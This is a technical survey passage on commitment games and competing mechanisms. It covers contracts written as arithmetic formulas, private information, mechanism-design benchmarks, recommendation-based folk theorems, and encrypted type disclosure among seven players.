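Peters and Szentes write contracts as formulas of arithmetic rather than as Turing machines, partly because a machine may run forever, leaving it unclear which actions its owner may take. They thought it arbitrary to allow only machines that always stop, so they chose a larger set of contracts. A formula avoids the problem because it is either true or false of given numbers, even if nobody can find out which.

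This is less of an advantage than it seems, because a formula can be false of every action, in which case the contract permits nothing. Szentes's later model excludes such contracts by definition, but no method can identify all of them, just as no method can identify every machine that runs forever. A modeller could likewise stipulate that the owner of a machine that never stops may take any action. Either rule makes the game well defined, but no court could apply it in every case.

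Their other reason is that a machine can recognise another machine's text but cannot, in general, determine what that machine does (Rice's theorem). In the 2009 draft, Peters and Szentes therefore propose a contract that cooperates with every text describing the same function as some target contract c\*. They say that this contract is obviously definable.

The proposed contract isn't definable if the other player can submit any definable contract. For any statement S of arithmetic, there is a contract that does the same as c\* if S is true and the opposite if S is false. The proposed contract would cooperate with this one exactly when S is true. Its formula would therefore define, within arithmetic, which statements of arithmetic are true. Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no such definition exists.

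The idea does work against a smaller set of opponents. Arithmetic can express the statement that two machines give the same output for every input, so a definable contract can cooperate with all the machines that behave like a given one, something no machine can do. But a court applying the contract would face questions that no general method can answer. This conflicts with Peters and Szentes's aim that players should be able to work out from the contracts what they have to do.

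They reply that the equilibria don't need such contracts. The contracts that support the outcomes in their theorem only fill in blanks, work out codes and compare numbers, all of which a machine can do. A reader who insists on computable contracts can therefore restrict the model to Turing machines. This is a good reply for the theorem above, because the free contract is computable too, and so both halves of the proof still work if players may submit only machines that always stop.

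Szentes raises a further problem with machines. As in Fortnow's model, a punisher's machine could simulate the deviator's machine and choose a punishment to suit, which might push the deviator below the minimax value. The free contract prevents this in the model above, because simulating it reveals only that every action is open. (Definability matters more when players have private information, because Peters and Szentes then use it to limit how far a punishment can depend on the deviation.)

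Peters and Szentes say that Gödel codes are only a convenience, in answer to the objection that nobody puts them into real contracts and that a judge may never have heard of them. A party can include the rule for calculating the codes in its own contract, and the others need only understand the language. Szentes adds that any language able to express arithmetic will do, such as English or Hungarian. A legislature could use Howard's method and exempt residents of any state whose law consists of a certain passage followed by the same passage in quotation marks.

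Actual legislatures use phrases such as "substantially similar" and leave officials and courts to decide which laws qualify. Like Nakayama's families of programs, this allows for differences in wording. But Nakayama's programs have an exact test for membership, whereas a state that writes its own version of the law can't be certain that a court elsewhere will find it similar enough.

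## Private information and competing mechanisms

All the results so far assume that the players know one another's payoffs. But a firm may not know its rival's costs, and a country may not know how strong its neighbour's army is. Game theorists call a player's private knowledge their *type*, and a game with types a *Bayesian game*. The players know how likely each type is, but each learns only their own type before choosing.

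Private types make conditional commitments harder in two ways. The best agreement usually depends on the players' types, so players have to reveal them, and a player may gain by lying. Punishment is also more difficult, because the action that most hurts one type of a player may hardly hurt another type, and a deviator who learns the punishers' types can prepare for their actions.

### What a central designer could do

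Economists compare what contracts can achieve with what a central *mechanism designer* could achieve. The designer asks each player privately for their type and then tells everyone what to do. Players who agree to take part bind themselves to follow these instructions. If a player refuses to take part, the others punish that player.

Let θ_i be player i's type, θ_−i the other players' types, and θ the full list. Let q(θ) be the designer's instructions, which may include a joint lottery. The rule q is *incentive compatible* if no player can gain by claiming to have some other type θ′_i while the others tell the truth:

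E[u_i(q(θ_i, θ_−i), θ) | θ_i] ≥ E[u_i(q(θ′_i, θ_−i), θ) | θ_i].

The rule is *interim individually rational* if, for every player i, the others have a punishment p that makes refusing unprofitable for every type of player i. The punishment may depend on the punishers' types. "Interim" means that player i knows θ_i but not θ_−i when choosing an action a:

E[u_i(q(θ), θ) | θ_i] ≥ max over a of E[u_i(a, p(θ_−i), θ) | θ_i].

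A designer can implement any rule that meets both conditions. If each player has only one possible type, nobody has anything to lie about, and the second condition reduces to the minimax condition for punishers who can coordinate.

### A contract that gives its author away

Peters and Szentes found that contracts that refer to one another can't always do as well as the designer. In one of their examples, Row has two equally likely types, and only Row knows which is the true one:

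| | Type 1, Column left | Type 1, Column right | Type 2, Column left | Type 2, Column right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row up** | 3, 3 | −1, 4 | 2, −1 | 0, 4 |
| **Row down** | 0, 4 | 2, −1 | −1, 4 | 3, 3 |

A designer can get the players 3 each by having them play up and left if Row is type 1, and down and right if Row is type 2. Row has no reason to lie, because either type would get 2 instead of 3 by claiming to be the other. If Column refuses to take part, Row can play down as type 1 and up as type 2. Column doesn't know the type, so both of its actions have an expected payoff of only 1.5.

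With contracts, Column's action can depend on Row's type only through the text of Row's contract. Row must therefore submit a different text for each type, and anyone who reads the text learns the type. Column can exploit this by submitting a contract that leaves both actions open and choosing after reading Row's contract.

Suppose Column finds that Row is type 1, and Row punishes by going up with probability π. Column then gets 4 − π from left and 5π − 1 from right. Row minimizes the larger of these by setting π = 5/6, which gives Column 19/6 either way. The same calculation for type 2 gives 19/6. Column can therefore get at least 19/6 (about 3.17) by deviating, which is more than the agreed 3, so no contracts can support the agreement.

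Row could hide its type by submitting the same contract in both cases, but then Column's contract couldn't select the matching action. According to Szentes, the key trade-off in the theory is that different types of a player want to make different commitments, but making them reveals information about the player's type. Szentes also says that the contracts achieve exactly what a designer could by asking players to state their types publicly, if anyone who refused to take part could respond to the answers.

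Revealing a type does no harm if the punishment also works against a player who has learned the type. In another example from Peters and Szentes, each type of Row has an action that gives Column a payoff of 0 whatever Column does. Contracts can then support the coordinated outcome. Row has one contract for each type, and Column's contract responds to the text of each with the matching action.

Contracts also do as well as the designer if the players' types are independent and each player's payoff depends only on their own type. The punishers can then ignore their own types and choose at random, with the same overall probabilities as in the designer's punishment, so reading their contracts no longer helps a deviator.

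### One response to every deviation

The other players' contracts could also respond differently to every possible deviating text, but Peters and Szentes prove that such tailored responses need be no harsher on a deviator than a fixed one. For any set of contracts the others submit, there is a single response that the deviator can get whichever commitment it chooses to make.

Suppose there were no such response. Then for every response p there would be some commitment f(p) that the deviator couldn't make while getting p. But the deviator can write a contract that refers to its own code, determines the response p that the other contracts make to that code, and commits to f(p). The deviator then gets p while making the commitment f(p), which contradicts the definition of f(p).

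The argument needs a language in which a contract can refer to what the other contracts do with its own code. Definable contracts can do this, which is why Peters and Szentes can show both what contracts can achieve and what they can't. The result covers only how contracts respond to the deviation. Players whose contracts leave them some choice can still adapt their actions to it.

### Keeping the deviator uninformed

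Forges (2013), in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, obtains a larger set of payoffs. Players who make conditional commitments after learning their own types can achieve exactly the payoffs that are feasible, incentive compatible and interim individually rational. These include 3 for each player in the example above.

The two results differ because of what a deviator can learn. Peters and Szentes let Column submit any definable contract, including one that waits until Column has read Row's contract. Celik and Peters point out that Forges restricts the available contracts instead. Interim individual rationality assumes that a deviator acts without knowing the others' types, so the threat to hold Column to 1.5 still counts.

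DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, give players more control over who learns their types. A player's device can disclose the player's true type to another player only if the other player has submitted the expected device. A deviator therefore learns nothing and is punished by players who know one another's types. Because disclosures are verifiable, players cannot lie about their types. The theorem therefore no longer requires incentive compatibility, and every feasible and interim individually rational payoff is achievable.

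DiGiovanni and Clifton's running example is a dispute between two countries over territory. Country 1 offers a division, but doesn't know whether country 2's army is weak or strong. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it will offer too little to satisfy a strong country 2, which will fight. Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point that country 1 could attack. It therefore keeps them out, and the countries go to war even though both would prefer a settlement. With conditional disclosure, country 2 can reveal its strength only to an opponent that has committed to a settlement and to leaving the weak point alone. DiGiovanni and Clifton also construct computer programs that do this, at least approximately, and describe their work as the first study of program equilibrium with private information.

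Private information also weakens the parallel with repeated games. Forges and Salomon (2014), in *Bayesian Repeated Games and Reputation*, study infinitely repeated games in which players know their own payoffs and don't discount the future. They assume that the other players can punish a player as harshly as possible without knowing that player's type. Every equilibrium payoff of such a game can also be achieved through commitments in a single round, but some payoffs achievable through commitments may not be equilibrium payoffs of the repeated game. Some repeated public-good games have no equilibrium.

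### If nobody can enforce the punishment

Players can also benefit from the information their contracts reveal. Celik and Peters assume that the players can enforce an agreement only if everyone accepts it. If anyone disagrees, all the contracts become void and the players choose whatever actions suit them, but the contracts they offered may still have changed what everyone believes.

In one of their examples, two firms choose how much to produce, and the price is 80 minus their total output. Suppose everyone knows that firm 1's cost is 48 per unit, while firm 2's is equally likely to be 52 or 80. If the firms fail to agree, firm 1's expected profit is about 204 when it has learned nothing about firm 2's cost. When firm 2's contract has revealed that cost, firm 1 earns 144 if the cost is 52 and 256 if it is 80, an average of 200.

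Firm 1 is worse off on average with more information because firm 2 also responds to the change. A low-cost firm 2 produces more when it knows that firm 1 expects strong competition and will cut back, so firm 1 has less to gain by refusing an agreement. Celik and Peters show that, through this effect, contracts can support some outcomes that a designer couldn't support if the designer also lacked the power to punish and had to offer terms that every type would accept.

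### Asking people who have seen both contracts

Most firms' contracts don't mention their competitors' contracts, but customers and suppliers often know what several firms are offering. Economists call the parties that commit to terms *principals* and those they deal with *agents*. A *mechanism* is a principal's commitment to respond to the agents' messages in a particular way. In an auction, for example, the messages are bids and the response is a sale. When several principals deal with the same agent, economists call it *common agency*.

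A single principal loses nothing by asking the agents only for their types. With several principals, the agents also know what the other principals have offered, and a principal may want to ask about that too. *Recommendation Mechanisms and Mechanism Design with Multiple Principals, and Multiple Agents*, an early draft by Yamashita, illustrates this with two retailers and two manufacturers. A retailer needs one component from each manufacturer to make a product that sells for 10. Each component costs 1 to make, and each manufacturer has part of the information about which model customers want.

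If the retailers ask only for this information, neither can keep the whole profit of 8, because the other could attract both manufacturers by paying slightly more than cost. Suppose retailer 1 also lets the manufacturers report a rival offer. If both report one, retailer 1 produces nothing and pays each manufacturer 10. Otherwise it pays each 1 and produces the right model. If retailer 2 tries to compete, both manufacturers can report its offer and collect 10 each from retailer 1. Retailer 2 can't afford to match that, so retailer 1 keeps the whole 8.

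The manufacturers would also get 10 each if they both reported a rival offer that didn't exist. The equilibrium still holds because one false report has no effect, but two manufacturers who could talk to each other would be strongly tempted to do this.

### Recommendations

Yamashita (2010), in *Mechanism Games With Multiple Principals and Three or More Agents*, developed the idea into a general method. The game works as follows:

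1. Each principal publicly commits to doing what most of the agents recommend. A recommendation can be a rule that depends on the agents' types.
2. The agents see what all the principals have committed to.
3. If every principal has made the expected commitment, the agents recommend that each carry out its part of the agreement.
4. If one principal has made a different commitment, the agents recommend that the others punish it.

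An agent might prefer not to punish, but if all the others recommend the same punishment, its dissent changes nothing, so it may as well go along with them. This requires at least three agents, because with two there would be no majority against a dissenter.

Yamashita proves that each principal in this kind of game has a threshold payoff, and that an outcome can occur in an equilibrium without randomisation exactly when it is incentive compatible and gives every principal at least their threshold. Peters and Troncoso Valverde (2012), in *A Folk Theorem for Competing Mechanisms*, object that finding the thresholds requires first working out practically all the equilibria, so the result does little more than restate the definition of equilibrium.

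They also apply the method to the prisoner's dilemma by adding two bystanders who have no actions and no stake in the result. Row and Column can each commit to the action that at least two of the other three people recommend. If both do, everyone recommends cooperation, and Row and Column get 2 each with the payoffs used in earlier sections. If Row instead commits to defecting, the two bystanders recommend that Column defect. Column then defects whatever Row recommends, and Row gets 1.

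Principals who can refer to one another's contracts don't need the agents to report deviations. Szentes studies this case with firms competing for customers, each of whom can deal with only one firm, and finds that the firms can collude to achieve what a monopolist would. He concludes that the law should forbid contracts that depend on other contracts, though he notes that such contracts don't guarantee collusion.

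### Seven players and two keys

Peters and Troncoso Valverde extended the recommendation game to players who all have private information and can all make commitments, so nobody is purely a principal or an agent. Their theorem, published in 2013, is that with enough players, an equilibrium can support any incentive-compatible and individually rational rule. The 2012 manuscript requires at least seven players. The rule may include joint lotteries, which the players run by adding random numbers, as Kalai and colleagues proposed.

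The difficulty is deciding when the players should reveal their types. The punishers may need to know one another's types, but players who already know that they will have to punish someone might lie about their own. They should therefore report their types before anyone knows whether there has been a deviation. At that point they expect the agreement to go ahead, and since it is incentive compatible, they have no reason to lie. But if they reported in public, a deviator could use the information, as Column did above.

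The players solve this by publishing their types in encrypted form. In a simple version, a player multiplies their type number by two secret keys and publishes the result. With type 2 and keys 5 and 7, the player publishes 70. Somebody who knows only the key 5 can work out that the type times the other key is 14. This doesn't reveal the type, because the other key could be any number, not just a whole one.

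The player privately sends one key to three players and the other key to three different players, so no recipient can decrypt the type alone. Everyone then sees the commitments, and the recipients report the keys they received. If one member of a group reports a different key from the other two, the players ignore that report. With only two reports, they couldn't tell which was false. The sender and the two groups of three make seven players. Without private information there would be no keys to exchange, and four players would be enough.

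A deviator receives random keys in the second round, so it never learns the others' types. The others also send it conflicting recommendations. Under the rules of this game, a commitment can depend on messages only if all the other players, or all but one, make the same recommendation, so the deviator can't use a commitment to make its action depend on their types either.

The theorem doesn't rule out other outcomes. The players make their recommendations after seeing the deviation, so they can adapt the punishment to it. This may hold a deviator to a lower payoff than the designer's punishment would. The manuscript leaves open exactly which outcomes this makes possible.

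### Agents who deal with only one principal

The recommendation method assumes that every agent sends messages to every principal, which is unrealistic in many markets. A worker usually takes one job, and a buyer at one auction may have no contact with the seller at another. *Competing Mechanisms and Folk Theorems* (Attar, Campioni and colleagues, 2021) studies such markets and gives two examples in which the usual minimax bound fails.

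In one example, two agents each choose which of two principals to deal with. Principal 2 can get up to 10 if exactly one agent comes, and suffers a large loss if both come or neither does. Suppose principal 1 can respond only to which agents come. Whatever principal 1 commits to, principal 2 can make a commitment that sends the agents to different principals and gets it the maximum of 10. By the usual reasoning, principal 2 should therefore never get less than 10 in equilibrium.

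Attar and colleagues then let one agent send principal 1 a single additional message. For every payoff from 0 to 10, there is now an equilibrium in which principal 2 gets that payoff. In the equilibrium where it gets 0, one agent comes to principal 2, which takes the action that agent prefers. Principal 2 would prefer a different action, but if it commits to that action, the agents start choosing at random where to go. Both or neither may then come to principal 2, and the risk of a large loss makes the change unprofitable.

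The punishment here comes from the agents' choices of where to go, and the result would still hold if they could send messages to both principals. It depends on the agents acting for themselves after seeing the commitments, whereas in the setting of the earlier bound they could only report.

In the other example, each agent communicates only with the principal they deal with, so principals can't learn enough from their own agents to punish one another. Many feasible outcomes would give both principals more than their minimax payoffs, but no equilibrium supports any of them. The bound can therefore be too high, as in the first example, or allow outcomes that the principals can't sustain.

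### Telling different agents different things

Principals can also weaken the recommendation method by informing agents selectively. In *Keeping the Agents in the Dark*, Attar, Campioni and colleagues (2025) let a principal commit to a mechanism and then privately tell each agent something different about how it will work. For instance, an auctioneer could tell only some bidders the reserve price.

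In one of their examples, two principals have directly opposed interests, and recommendations can hold one of them to its lowest possible payoff. That principal can do better by privately telling one agent, but not the others, how its mechanism will respond. The informed agent's interests then match the principal's, so the agent no longer helps punish it. This guarantees the principal more than that lowest payoff, even if the principals' contracts can refer to one another. Some equilibria that rely on recommendations therefore disappear once principals can make private disclosures.

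Private disclosures can also create new equilibria. A principal can divide information about its decision among the agents so that no agent learns anything from its own part, just as no single key reveals a type in the seven-player game. The agents pass their parts to another principal, who combines them and coordinates with the first. Attar and colleagues give an example in which ordinary mechanisms can't achieve this coordination, however much the agents can say.

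They also prove that principals need only one round of such communication. Each principal sends every agent a private signal, and the agents then report their types and the signals they received from the other principals. Longer exchanges, in which principals reveal their mechanisms bit by bit, produce the same set of equilibrium outcomes. This result needs only two agents, whereas Yamashita's theorem needs three.

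### Reciprocity without reading

Tennenholtz's programs can cooperate because each one reads the other. In the prisoner's dilemma with two bystanders, Column's commitment doesn't refer to Row's, and a clerk could carry it out by counting recommendations. Reciprocity therefore doesn't require computers or contracts that refer to one another. People who have seen both commitments can make each player's action depend on the other's commitment, provided that there are enough of these people and they expect one another to report honestly.
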